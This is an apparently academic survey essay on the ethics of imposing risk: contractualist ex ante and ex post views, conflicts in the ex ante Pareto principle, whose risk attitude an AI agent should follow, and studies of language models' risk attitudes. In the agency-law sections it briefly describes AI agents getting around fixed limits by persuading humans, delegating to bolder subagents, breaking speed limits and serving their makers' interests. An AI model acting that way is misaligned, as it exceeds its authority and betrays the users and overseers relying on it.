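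But the hostages might not all accept this calculation. A cautious hostage with the risk function p² scores firing at the ordinary box at about 9.25 and firing at the 25 boxes at about 9.50, so she prefers the second. If all the hostages are like her, an agent who judges the options as they do can save Zeta whether or not the glass is opaque. This is only a partial answer to Rüger, because with 40 or more hostages, even hostages this cautious would prefer the villain to fire at the ordinary box.

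The ex ante form also has trouble with the polluter who could use either a pond or a river. Each person's complaint is weaker if he uses the river, so under the theory he should use it, even though he will probably harm someone there. The theory handles the man in the cottage well, but for a reason that sometimes leads to bad results. John seems about right to conclude that ex ante contractualism captures our intuitions in many prevention paradox cases and identifies considerations that any ethics of risk needs, even if it can't be a complete one.

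### Can the ex post view allow ordinary life?

If somebody's death is always the strongest complaint, it is hard to see how anyone could justify running lorries through a town. Over enough years, one of them will kill a pedestrian, and no single shopper loses nearly as much from an empty shelf. The same argument would ban aircraft and most building work. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, raises this objection to contractualists generally. She argues that many of their principles are aggregation under another name. The rest, she argues, work only in a few unusual cases and would rule out all action if extended to ordinary conduct, because nearly all of it puts someone at some risk.

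Ex post contractualists can reply that bans kill people too. Without lorries, a chemist would eventually run out of a drug that somebody needs, and that person's complaint would be as strong as the pedestrian's. This is a good defence of lorries carrying medicine, but not of lorries carrying garden furniture. Ex post contractualists could also treat a person's complaint as weaker when the harm was improbable. That would permit the furniture lorries, but ex ante theorists do this too, so an ex post contractualist would need to say how much the improbability of a harm weakens the complaint.

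Another response is to allow the activity and compensate those it harms. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* considers this for routine activities, as opposed to Frick's single large decisions. The risks of routine activities often aren't the same for everyone, so we can't divide them into a million identical gambles as Frick does with the vaccines. For example, a family living under a flight path may never fly. Telling them that the airport was in their interest is not much use, but a fund that pays for their injuries gives them something in return. Compensation does less for those who die. If Jones had waited until she had cancer before going to court, she might have died before the money could help her much.

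Despite these difficulties, Rüger thinks contractualists should adopt an amended version of the ex post view. The problems on each side suggest that neither kind of complaint is enough by itself. A pedestrian who dies has lost their life, however small the risk was, and the man in the cottage has a complaint about his prospects even if the wind changes and he survives. An agent who has to answer to both would need a way to weigh their complaints, and contractualists haven't yet agreed on one.

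### When everyone prefers the worse option

Frick's argument uses expected utilities, as though every child were risk-neutral. If an agent should defer to people's own attitudes to risk, it is more natural to state the ex ante Pareto principle in terms of their preferences. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* says that if everyone prefers one risky option to another before the outcome is known, the person choosing for them should prefer it too. Thoma thinks that anyone who accepts deference to a single patient is very probably committed to this principle for groups. The principle sounds hard to deny, since an agent who broke it would be overruling everyone she was supposed to serve.

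But suppose an agent must choose between two policies for Ann and Bob, and the results depend on one toss of a fair coin. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for the person who gets it:

| | Heads: Ann | Heads: Bob | Tails: Ann | Tails: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 40 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Policy B | 101 | 41 | 1 | 41 |

Ann is cautious, with the risk function p². She scores policy B at 1 + (0.25 × 100) = 26, so she prefers the certain 40 she gets under policy A. Bob is risk-neutral. Policy A is worth 50 to him on average and policy B only 41, so he also prefers policy A.

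If we ignore which person gets which amount, the better-off person has one unit more under policy B than under policy A however the coin lands, and so does the worse-off person. If it lands heads, the two amounts are 100 and 40 under policy A, and 101 and 41 under policy B. If it lands tails, they are 40 and 0 under policy A, and 41 and 1 under policy B. An agent who cares equally about Ann and Bob could therefore know in advance that policy B will have the better result, and also that both of them would vote against it.

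The philosopher Simon Blessenohl showed in 2020 that this kind of conflict is general. According to Thoma, he found that if principles like ex ante Pareto allow for attitudes to risk other than neutrality, they are incompatible with other attractive requirements on social choice, such as preferring a gamble that is sure to bring about a better outcome. Jacob Nebel adds in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that Blessenohl's proof makes fairly weak assumptions about how society should choose.

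The conflict is different from an older one about equality. In an example of Nebel's, two people can either get 3 each for certain or toss a coin for who gets 8 and who gets nothing. The toss is worth 4 to each on average, so both prefer it if they are risk-neutral. The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve think we may sometimes overrule such preferences, because we know that the toss will leave one person much worse off than the other. That argument gives no reason to choose one policy over the other for Ann and Bob, because the gap between them is 60 after heads and 40 after tails under both. So even someone who doesn't care about equality faces the conflict.

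People who do care about it face a further difficulty. Nissan-Rozen (2020), in *Weighing and Aggregating Reasons under Uncertainty*, describes a case in which two people both prefer one policy, although another would produce more total well-being in each state of the world and share it equally. There are two equally likely states. Under the first policy, a risk-neutral person gets 0 or 7 units of well-being, and a cautious person gets 2.7 either way. Under the second, they both get 1.9 in one state and 4.9 in the other. The risk-neutral person values the first policy at 3.5 and the second at 3.4, and the cautious person values them at 2.7 and 2.65, so both prefer the first.

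Nissan-Rozen identifies three principles that can't all be true. The first is the ex ante Pareto principle. The second, which he calls the Common Principle, is that a policy is better if it is certain to produce more well-being and to share it more equally. The third is that people may weigh the same chances differently. He also shows that the principles can conflict even when one person is risk-neutral and another gives only slightly more weight to one of two equally likely states.

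### One attitude for everyone

The conflict over Ann and Bob disappears if the agent judges both of their prospects by the same attitude to risk. If she treats Ann as risk-neutral, policy B is worth 51 to Ann. If she instead gives Bob the risk function p², policy A is worth only 25 to him. In either case, policy A is no longer better for both.

People who share an attitude to risk can still all prefer an option that is worse in total and less equal. Suppose two people both have the bold risk function √p, and a fair coin toss would give 10 to one of them and nothing to the other. Each values the toss at about 7.1, so both prefer it to having 6 each, even though 6 each is better in total and perfectly equal. According to Nissan-Rozen, conflicts with the Common Principle can't arise when everyone is risk-neutral or, in Buchak's theory, when everyone has the same risk-averse attitude. Thoma reports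 that Nissan-Rozen and Jonathan Fiat later used a result of this kind to support limiting agents, at least sometimes, to a single attitude that is neutral or cautious. They accept that a duty to defer to known attitudes could undermine the argument.

A shared attitude doesn't guarantee good choices either. Nebel imagines Cat and Dan, who both use the cautious function p², and a society with the same caution that also gives a weight of three quarters to whoever is worse off and one quarter to whoever is better off. Each state has a probability of 50%:

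| | State 1: Cat | State 1: Dan | State 2: Cat | State 2: Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 20 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Policy D | 20 | 15 | 60 | 20 |

Policy D is better than policy C for Dan, who gets 15 or 20 instead of 10 or 20, and for Cat, who gets 20 or 60 instead of 20 or 50. Both would choose it whatever their attitudes to risk. But the society scores the outcomes of policy C at 20 in each state, and those of policy D at 16.25 in state 1 and 30 in state 2. Because it is also cautious about variation in this overall score, it values policy D at about 19.7 and picks policy C. No individual bears that variation, and Nebel notes that the society would choose policy D if it were risk-neutral about the overall score. An official who has already allowed for people's caution in judging their prospects should therefore be wary of adding more caution on behalf of the public.

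Making the worst prospects as good as possible is also not enough. In a third policy of Nebel's, Cat gets 10 in state 1 and 50 in state 2, and Dan gets 20 in either state. Each values their own prospect at 20, whereas policy D is worth 30 to Cat and only 16.25 to Dan. Someone who wanted to help the person with the worst prospects would therefore choose the third policy. Yet in state 1 it leaves the two people with 20 and 10, while policy D would leave them with 20 and 15. In state 2 it leaves them with 50 and 20, while policy D would leave them with 60 and 20. This is awkward for ex ante contractualists because the case involves no disagreement about risk.

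Using a single risk attitude for everyone also has an obvious drawback for Ann. If the agent treats her as risk-neutral and picks policy B, Ann gives up a certain 40 for a gamble with an even chance of leaving her with 1. She could fairly say that this is exactly what she wanted to avoid. An official who ranks treatments by expected QALYs does the same to cautious patients. Doing so is easier to justify when the official acts for millions of people whose attitudes she can't discover than when two people have told her what they want.

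### The average attitude and the most cautious one

Scharding (2020), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects that contractualists who set a limit on acceptable risk, by comparing prospects or in other ways, ignore how much people's attitudes to risk differ, so some people could reasonably reject the limit. She also thinks letting each person set the limit would be unworkable, for much the same reason that giving everyone a veto would be. She therefore proposes calculating the population's average attitude to risk and permitting only risks that fall within it.

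Averaging the risks that people would accept bases the public's limits on what people actually think about risk, but the average can be far from what most of them would accept. Suppose nine residents of a street would accept a yearly risk of death of one in a million from a new pipeline, and the tenth, who races motorcycles, would accept one in a thousand. The average is about one in 10,000, a hundred times what the other nine would accept. Using the median, which is one in a million, would protect the nine from the motorcyclist's influence. But a neighbour who would accept only a much smaller risk could still ask why other people's boldness should decide what may happen to her. Her objection is awkward for contractualists, who started by refusing to let large numbers of people override one person's complaint.

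The average doesn't describe Bob well either. He and Ann give a 50% chance an average weight of 0.375. At that weight, policy A is worth 37.5 to Bob and policy B is worth 41, so an agent could choose policy B and claim to be improving Bob's prospects, though Bob would disagree.

A contractualist could instead judge everyone's prospects by the most cautious reasonable attitude, which is Buchak's rule for people whose attitudes we don't know. The neighbour then can't complain that the limit is too bold unless her own caution is unreasonable, and the conflict with the Common Principle disappears. But Buchak's rule calls for this caution only when attitudes are unknown. If the agent knows that Bob is risk-neutral, the rule requires the agent to respect that, and the conflict with the Common Principle returns.

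Public officials are usually somewhere in between. They can learn from experiments like Holt and Laury's roughly how many people are cautious, but not which people. Nissan-Rozen uses this against Buchak's argument about how a society should distribute benefits. In that argument, people choose a policy knowing how much well-being each person would have, but not their own place in society, their own attitude to risk or how attitudes to risk are distributed. Nissan-Rozen sees no reason to allow information about the distribution of well-being but not about the distribution of risk attitudes, because knowing how many people are cautious doesn't make someone less impartial if she doesn't know whether she is one of them. He argues that if she is allowed to know this number, she will be led back to the ex ante Pareto principle and its conflicts.

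### Should Ann and Bob get what they want?

Policy B adds one unit to the better-off position and one to the worse-off position, but who holds each position depends on the coin. If it lands heads, Ann has 61 more than under policy A and Bob has 59 less. If it lands tails, Ann has 39 less and Bob has 41 more. Policy B therefore can't be justified on the ground that it leaves everyone with one unit more.

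Suppose that policy B were already in force and Ann and Bob could trade. Ann would exchange her gamble for Bob's certain 41, and each would pay one unit to arrange the trade, which would result in policy A. People make this kind of trade whenever they buy insurance, and few of us would stop them just because the insurer's costs slightly reduce the total. If Ann and Bob would be entitled to make the trade themselves, it is hard to see why an agent acting for them should refuse to make it.

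The strength of this reason may depend on why Ann is cautious. Nissan-Rozen points out that the Common Principle is based only on final outcomes, so it leaves out any reasons people have for disliking risk. If Ann would lie awake until the coin lands, the table omits something that matters to her, and including it would lower her figures under policy B. If we included all such reasons, policy B might not produce more well-being. If caution is only her way of pursuing what she wants, the figures may be complete and the case for policy B is strongest, but the agent's duty to defer to her caution is also less clear.

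When both people are competent adults who understand the gamble and have asked for policy A, the agent should probably choose it. She can explain the result to either of them afterwards. If Bob ends up with nothing, she can tell him that he had the prospect he wanted. If she had chosen policy B and Ann had ended up with 1, the agent could tell Ann only that somebody would have been even worse off under policy A, and Ann could reply that Bob had been willing to take that chance.

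Repetition would change the answer, as it did for Buchak's coin flips. If Ann and Bob faced a hundred independent tosses and their results added up, even Ann would prefer policy B, and only Bob would oppose it. The conflict is therefore most serious for risks that people face once, such as a major operation or a flood.

An official can sometimes avoid the problem by letting people choose their own level of risk. A pension scheme can offer a safe fund and a risky one, so Ann and Bob can each choose the prospect they prefer without the official having to know anything about them. But a flood barrier can have only one height, so she has to choose it for cautious and bold people alike.

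## For whom does an AI agent take risks: its user or its maker?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a user with little supervision, such as by buying shares or booking flights. The company that makes one can give every copy the same attitude to risk or let each user choose. If thousands of people let copies of one agent invest their savings, each user sees a few decisions about her own money, but the company settles thousands of similar decisions at once when it designs the agent.

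Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, assumes that artificial agents such as self-driving cars and trading programs are not yet morally responsible for anything, so we have to treat their choices as standing in for some person's. That person could be the user, or whoever would have made the decision before the machine existed. It could also be a designer or regulator, who controls many machines together. Thoma calls the difficulty of deciding between them the moral proxy problem. The answer matters for assigning blame after an accident, and she argues that it also affects how much risk the machine should take.

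### One bet or a hundred?

Thoma compares her examples with an old puzzle from the economist Paul Samuelson. Suppose somebody offers a bet on a fair coin that pays $200 on heads and costs $100 on tails. Many people would refuse it once but accept a hundred such bets in a row. The table also shows what happens if a single toss decides all hundred bets. Its last column gives the value of each option to a cautious person who uses Buchak's formula with the risk function p²:

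| | Average result | Chance of an overall loss | Value to a cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet | +$50 | 50% | −$25 |
| 100 independent bets | +$5,000 | about 0.04% | about +$4,150 |
| 100 bets on the same toss | +$5,000 | 50% | −$2,500 |

A hundred independent bets lose money overall only if 33 or fewer of them win, which almost never happens. According to Thoma, Samuelson's main concern was that refusing one bet and accepting many is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. But if different people make the two choices, neither person has to be inconsistent. A user whose AI agent can make one such bet may reasonably want it to refuse, while a designer who decides for a hundred users would be strangely timid to refuse all their bets.

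The designer's argument depends on the bets being independent, as Thoma assumes in her examples. Copies of one model have had the same training, so they may well make the same mistakes. If a hundred copies misread the same company's accounts, their bets are closer to a single bet than to a hundred independent ones, and the designer has no better reason to accept them than a single user has.

Even a small chance of a shared error limits how far adding more copies can reduce the risk of an overall loss. Suppose the bets are independent unless the model has a hidden flaw that makes every copy lose, and the chance of such a flaw is 5%. The chance of an overall loss is then about 5% with either a hundred copies or a million, but if the flaw exists, a million copies would lose $100 million. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading as an example of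 what fast, numerous and correlated systems can cause.

Thoma's own examples involve lives. An automated rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The second choice saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks a human coordinator who made the first would be neither irrational nor immoral. Suppose a designer has to settle a hundred such choices in advance. The safe policy saves 100 people. The risky one saves 150 on average, and its chance of saving fewer than 100 is again about 0.04%. Thoma concludes that the safe policy seems unreasonably cautious from the designer's position.

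The size of the gamble's advantage also matters. Thoma mentions a version in which the risky rescue has only a 34% chance of success, so it saves 1.02 people on average. Over a hundred rescues, the risky policy would have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe one. Reducing that chance to 1% would take some 27,000 independent rescues, and few rescue services can expect to face that many such choices.

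### The cost of either answer

Designers usually take the wider perspective without discussing it. They list a machine's goals, decide how to trade them off, and program or train the machine to maximize its expected score. Thoma points out that this makes the machine risk-neutral about the score. Risk neutrality suits someone making many independent choices, but many users wouldn't choose that way for themselves. If AI agents stand in for their users, she thinks they should have adjustable risk settings. Where makers can't offer these, she suggests using Buchak's rule for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, which would make the machines cautious.

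Both answers have drawbacks. If AI agents followed their users, the results would almost certainly be worse overall. Designers would have to ignore consequences they can plainly foresee, and regulators would have to accept the worse results. If AI agents followed their designers, they would make choices their users would reject even after careful thought. Companies or governments would also gain control over decisions that people used to make separately.

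One argument for following users' preferences is that reasonable people disagree about risk, and neither a state nor a company should impose one view on everybody. This argument is weaker when people's choices affect one another. Thoma cites Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who describe drivers who each choose a selfish setting for their self-driving cars, although they would all prefer that everyone's car had an altruistic setting. A compulsory altruistic setting would suit every driver. But in Thoma's examples, each machine's results don't depend on what the others do, so a compulsory setting gives a cautious user nothing in return for the extra risk.

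Thoma argues that making users and makers share responsibility for what a machine does, as many writers on AI propose, doesn't settle how a designer should program the machine to handle risk, and may be unfair. Suppose a risk-neutral rescue system sends the team to an accident where it saves nobody, when it could certainly have saved one person at another. It seems harsh to blame the local authority that uses the system if the authority would have sent the team to the other accident. But if a cautious system leads to more deaths over the years, it seems just as harsh to blame designers who were only following the authority's wishes.

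Luck also complicates the question of who is responsible. Two people may use identical self-driving cars in the same way, but only one of the cars may meet a stumbling pedestrian. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, whose work Thoma discusses, think it would be unfair to hold only the unlucky owner responsible, and would spread responsibility across all users. Thoma observes that holding the company responsible would also solve this problem, and that it would then make sense to consider the choice from the company's perspective.

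### Who pays for the losing bets?

One person who makes a hundred of Samuelson's bets can use her wins to cover her losses. But if a hundred users make one bet each, about fifty of them lose $100, and the winners don't have to compensate them. The company can truthfully say that its users gained about $5,000 in total, but no user receives that total. A cautious user who lost $100 has the same complaint as Thoma's patient, who gains nothing from the good luck of her doctor's other patients.

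When the stakes are money, the company could remove the complaint by pooling the results. If it gave each user a hundredth of the total wins and losses, each would receive $50 on average, with a 0.04% chance of losing anything. That share is worth about $42 even to the cautious user, who valued the single bet at −$25. So a maker that wants its AI agents to be risk-neutral with other people's savings can use pooling to make this acceptable to those people. Pooling doesn't help if all the bets depend on the same toss, because each user's share is then the same as the result of her own bet.

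Nobody can pool lives in this way, but people can share the risk before they know who will need rescuing. Suppose one person is trapped at the first accident and three at the second. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four has a 25% chance of survival if the team goes to the first accident and a 37.5% chance if it goes to the second. If survival is all that matters to her, she will prefer the second policy however cautious she is, because it gives her a better chance of surviving. The rescue service can therefore justify the gamble to the people it serves, as long as they are about equally likely to be in any of the four positions. But if the small accidents mostly happen in villages and the large ones in cities, the villagers have good reason to object.

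This suggests that the human coordinator's caution should not have counted for much. The coordinator was cautious about the total number of people saved, and none of the victims faces a gamble over that total. Thoma's other main example has the same feature. A self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian who may stumble into the road, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Its passenger is safe either way. Over 100,000 such choices, staying in the lane would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes would kill 200. Thoma thinks many human drivers would still stay in the lane to rule out killing two people, and that doing so would be neither irrational nor immoral.

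But the pedestrian would then face three times the risk that each of the other two people would face if the car changed lanes. It is hard to see why the passenger's attitude to risk should decide this when she is the only one who isn't in danger. The moral proxy problem is harder when the user herself bears the losses, as when an AI agent invests her savings. A maker that overrides her caution there can't claim to be protecting anyone else.

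### Representatives and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues approach the problem by asking what job the AI agent does. Suppose an AI assistant plans evenings out for Kate, the cautious diner in one of their examples. She would rather book a mediocre restaurant than take a 50% chance of getting a table at one she likes more than twice as much.

If the assistant is Kate's representative, it should do what she would do. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare such an assistant to a lawyer or a personal assistant, whom others take to speak for the client. If it writes emails in Kate's name and makes offers she would find rash, it misrepresents her even if the offers turn out well. If the assistant is an off-the-shelf tool, Kate uses it to get good results, much as she might use a travel agent, and nobody takes its choices to express her character. A representative should therefore defer to Kate's attitude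 to risk, while the maker of a tool may choose the tool's attitude to risk.

They take ready-made investment portfolios as a model for such tools. In an example from the American broker Charles Schwab, a conservative portfolio with 30% in shares would have returned 8.1% a year between 1970 and 2014, with a largest loss of 14%. An aggressive portfolio with 80% in shares would have returned 10% a year, with a largest loss of 44.4%. Customers can understand this choice without a theory of risk. The broker also limits the choice by offering no portfolio made up entirely of shares or entirely of bonds.

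The distinction is useful, but many AI agents will do both jobs. One that plans Kate's holiday might write to a hotel in her name and then choose between a cheap flight with a tight connection and a more expensive direct one. Only the letter represents her to someone else. But her holiday suffers if she misses the connection, which is a good reason for the agent to follow her attitude to risk when choosing the flight too. In deciding whose attitude to follow, whether the agent speaks for its user seems to matter less than whether she has to live with the result.

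An AI agent can respect a user's caution and still accept some gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that automation may let people make some kinds of choice far more often, and that caution about each one then makes less sense. Kate might refuse Samuelson's bet if she could make it only once. If her AI agent can make a hundred independent bets for her in a week, she should want it to accept them, because her own wins will pay for her losses. Thoma's contrast between a user's single choice and a designer's many choices leaves out users who make many choices through their agents. A maker could respect Kate's caution by letting her set a monthly limit on her losses and allowing the agent to take small, separate risks within it.

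### What developers owe their users

A maker that wants to follow its users still has to decide how far to do so. Clatterbuck and colleagues start from *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the British case behind the modern law of negligence, which requires people to take reasonable care to avoid injuring those whom their actions closely and directly affect. Just as the maker of a bicycle helmet has to make sure that it protects the rider's head, the maker of an AI agent has to take care over choices that the maker won't be there to supervise.

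A driver who sets off knowing her brakes are bad is reckless, while one who has never had them checked is negligent. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that, to avoid negligence, developers should test AI agents with different attitudes to risk before releasing them and tell users the results. For example, the maker of a travel assistant could publish how often users of its cautious and bold versions missed flights and how long they waited in airports. Testing and reporting are easier for a tool that comes in three versions than for a representative that behaves differently for every user.

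To avoid recklessness, developers may have to refuse some settings that users ask for. An extremely risk-seeking financial assistant might put all of a client's money into lottery tickets, and Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that offering one would be responsible. They accept that such limits are paternalistic and controversial, and they don't think anyone can draw a general line, because the right limit depends on the stakes and the kind of decision. But they point out that a human adviser can't stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency and doesn't have to help him do it. A developer could take the same position, and the client could still buy the lottery tickets himself. This would be less reassuring if a few companies made nearly all AI agents and their refusal left him with no practical way to invest as he liked.

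Limiting an AI agent's attitude to risk may not be enough, because caution about one thing can lead to recklessness about another. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine someone who is very anxious not to be late. Her self-driving car might calculate that the surest way to arrive on time is to drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit. Developers therefore have to restrict what an agent may do as well as how it weighs outcomes.

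Developers also need to choose a default for users who express no preference. Buchak's rule would make this default cautious, but Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that a developer who picks a cautious default is relying on its own attitude to risk. The developer may also be protecting itself, since the law, they note, is more likely to compensate people for actual losses than for missed gains. A company that mainly fears lawsuits would make its AI agents more cautious than many users want.

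Developers might try to avoid these decisions by asking the user to approve each plan just before the agent acts. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that this isn't genuine approval unless the user has enough time and information to understand what the agent is about to do and why.

### Can software have an agent's duties?

A nephew who manages his aunt's savings must stay within his authority, be loyal to her and act with care. American agency law doesn't impose these duties on an AI agent that manages her savings, because a legal agent must be a human being, an organisation or some other body that can have rights and obligations (Kolt, 2025, *Governing AI Agents*). Kolt still uses agency law as a guide to the problems AI agents will cause and to possible solutions.

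In Kolt's main example, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user doesn't specify the limits of the agent's authority, such as what it may sell, which website it may use or how much risk it may take. If no available investment is better than a fair bet on average, and the agent can't borrow, no strategy has more than a 10% chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million. Without a limit on risk, an AI agent designed only to reach the target might therefore accept a 90% chance of losing everything. A human agent must interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably want, and must sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, because they would then be more likely to ask.

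An AI agent that asked about everything would be useless, and instructions are often clear enough to act on without asking. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe an employer who tells her assistant at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant can send it by FedEx for $150, by UPS for $100 or by ordinary post for $75. He probably has authority to choose FedEx, because she stressed the urgency and didn't mention the cost. Her emphasis on urgency also suggests that she would pay extra to reduce the risk of a late delivery.

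Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly to AI agents, which they regard as fundamentally software. They propose using the law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and letting software engineers work out how to satisfy it. To keep AI agents within their authority, they rely partly on the interfaces through which programs send requests to one another. For example, a bank's computer could refuse any payment an AI agent requests above the user's limit. They cite a 2025 newspaper report about an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs, a purchase that a low enough limit would have stopped.

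This protects the user better than a lawsuit in one respect, because the bank stops the payment before she loses any money. But it limits spending better than it limits risk. A bank can easily check whether a payment is below $500, but not whether the shares it pays for are too risky for this particular user. Capable AI agents may also find ways around fixed limits. Kolt cites OpenAI researchers who suggest that an AI agent with permission to send emails could persuade a human to do what the agent itself is not allowed to do.

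A user's choice of a cautious setting also stops protecting her if her AI agent passes the task to a bolder one. Kolt points out that some AI agents can already create other AI agents to help them. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if he reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when he can't reach her.

Developers already train AI systems to act in line with human values, which they call value alignment, but Desai and Riedl find that this work leaves out an agent's duties to be loyal and to avoid conflicts of interest. They propose adding those duties to the training. They also want AI agents to explain themselves before they act, so that a user can prevent a mistake, and afterwards, so that she can correct it. These explanations would help with risk if they included the chance of a bad result and how bad it could be.

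### An agent with nothing to lose

A human agent usually has personal reasons to be careful. He wants to be paid, he fears a lawsuit, and he may feel guilty if his client loses her savings. An AI agent has no assets to repay a loss with, and Kolt doubts that fines or prison could deter it. Giving it money of its own might make things worse. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver, who argues that a program designed to care about its own resources would have the kind of conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent.

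So someone other than the AI agent has to pay. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a refund that company policy didn't allow. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said, but a Canadian tribunal held it to the promise.

The rules on who pays for losses will also affect how much risk AI agents take. Suppose the maker of an investment agent must repay every loss and gets no share of the gains. It would lose $50 on average whenever the agent made Samuelson's bet, so it would forbid the bet. The New York court in *King v Talbot* gave trustees the same reason to avoid shares. Now suppose the maker takes 20% of each gain and pays for none of the losses. It would earn an average of $10 even from a bet that pays $100 on heads and costs $200 on tails, while the user would lose an average of $60.

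Making the maker liable only for carelessness would avoid both problems. A trustee has to repay a loss only if he breached his duty, and courts now judge his investments as a whole. Similarly, a maker could be liable if it failed to test its AI agent or ignored a user's stated limits, but not for ordinary bad luck. The user would need evidence to tell carelessness from bad luck. One proposal Kolt discusses is to keep detailed logs of what AI agents do, which could show whether the user's agent had stayed within her limits before the loss.

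The maker's interests are a further problem. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but notes that profit-making companies are developing the most advanced ones. An AI agent might use its user's confidential information for marketing, or recommend a risky fund because the agent's maker earns more from it. A human agent with such an interest would have to disclose it to the client and get the client's consent. Kolt leaves open whether companies that have invested so much in AI agents may expect the agents to serve them to some degree. If the comparison with human agents holds, companies may expect this only when the user knows and has agreed.

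One company may even act for both sides of a deal. Kolt gives the example of a buyer's AI agent that negotiates the price of a product with a seller's AI agent, where the same company developed and runs both. A human agent may not help the other side in a deal he is making for his principal. The user's attitude to risk could also work against her, because an AI agent she has asked to be cautious may accept a higher price so as not to lose the deal. She might be content to pay for that safety, but the company would know how much her caution was costing her, and a loyal agent would tell her.

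## Can an AI agent be matched to its user's attitude to risk?

A developer that wants an AI agent to be as cautious as its user has to find out how cautious the user is and then get the agent to match. Most AI agents run on language models, which learn from human writing and then from further training by their developers. These models behave as if they had an attitude to risk even when nobody has chosen one for them, so the developer also needs to know how cautiously the model already behaves.

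### How cautious are language models by default?

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave the same three tasks to 100 people and six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. The people and models steered a drone through a wind they couldn't observe directly, decided how urgently patients needed treatment, and divided money among investments of low, medium and high volatility. For each decision, they also rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the decisions into five levels, from cautious to aggressive, and compared decisions made at the same level of perceived danger. This distinguishes a model that avoids volatile investments because it rates the danger as high from one that avoids them even when it rates the danger as low.

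Most of the models were consistent. At similar levels of perceived danger, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made decisions at the same level 99.7% of the time on average, while Grok 4, the least consistent, did so 80.3% of the time. The other five models ranked in the same order from most cautious to most aggressive in all three tasks, but Grok 4 was the most aggressive of the six with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. All six fell within a narrow band near the human average, while people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive.

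The narrow band is less surprising than it sounds, because six people would probably also vary less than a hundred would. The measure separates beliefs about danger from decisions, but it doesn't separate a model's attitude to risk from what it values. A model that treats a patient as urgent may be cautious, or it may just give more weight to the patient's life than to the cost of a bed. In the drone task, the models rated the danger after the flight, so a model that had flown badly might have rated the same wind as more dangerous.

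Larger differences appeared when models played poker. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) first seated six copies of the same model at each table for 30 sessions of 100 hands. GPT-5.4 played about 45% of its hands and raised the betting early in about 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro played 18–23% and raised early in 6–15%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell in between.

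When the six models played one another, GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini more cautious, while the other four didn't change significantly. In games between identical copies of a model, the researchers also raised a compulsory bet from 10 chips to 200, while each player still started with 1,000. Most models then took fewer risks. Claude cut back the most, and Gemini hardly changed. So two agents that seem equally cautious when little is at stake may behave differently when the stakes rise.

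Poker is an imperfect test of attitude to risk, though, because it also tests skill. Against opponents who often fold, a player who cares only about average winnings should play more hands. GPT-5.4 won about 31% of the hands at the mixed tables and Gemini about 8%, so some of GPT-5.4's apparent boldness may have been good strategy. Winning more hands doesn't prove this, since a player who enters more hands can also lose more chips.

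A model can also give a cautious answer without having a cautious way of choosing. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, an old puzzle about gambling. Somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is:

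(1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + (1/8 × $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

This sum is infinite, but people will pay only a small amount to play. Most of the models gave answers similar to people's. With a setting that lets answers vary between runs, 26 of the 28 models gave a finite price, and the median was $10.

The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes its average payout $21. With the same setting, 26 of the 28 models based their price on that average. The limited game can never pay out more than the original, so a person should not pay more for it. Yet many models that had offered $10 or less for the original must have offered about twice as much for the limited one. The models seem to calculate an answer when they can, and otherwise give the kind of price a person would.

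Asking the models to imagine they were human made their pattern of answers more human in 23 of 112 comparisons and left it unchanged in 73. Huang and colleagues took the human patterns from earlier research instead of putting the same questions to people, and they switched off extended reasoning in most of the models. Despite these limitations, a maker who has seen an agent turn down one gamble shouldn't assume it will turn down a similar one whose value is easier to calculate.

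### Setting the attitude

The easiest way to change a model's attitude to risk is to tell it to be bolder or more cautious. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small models a 13-question test that financial planners use, where a higher score means more willingness to take risks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored about 23 with neutral instructions, 45 when told to be aggressive and 16 when told to be cautious. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) gave a larger model eight descriptions of a person's attitude to risk and had it play a game in which the places with the most food also had the most predators. The model's choices became bolder as the descriptions did.

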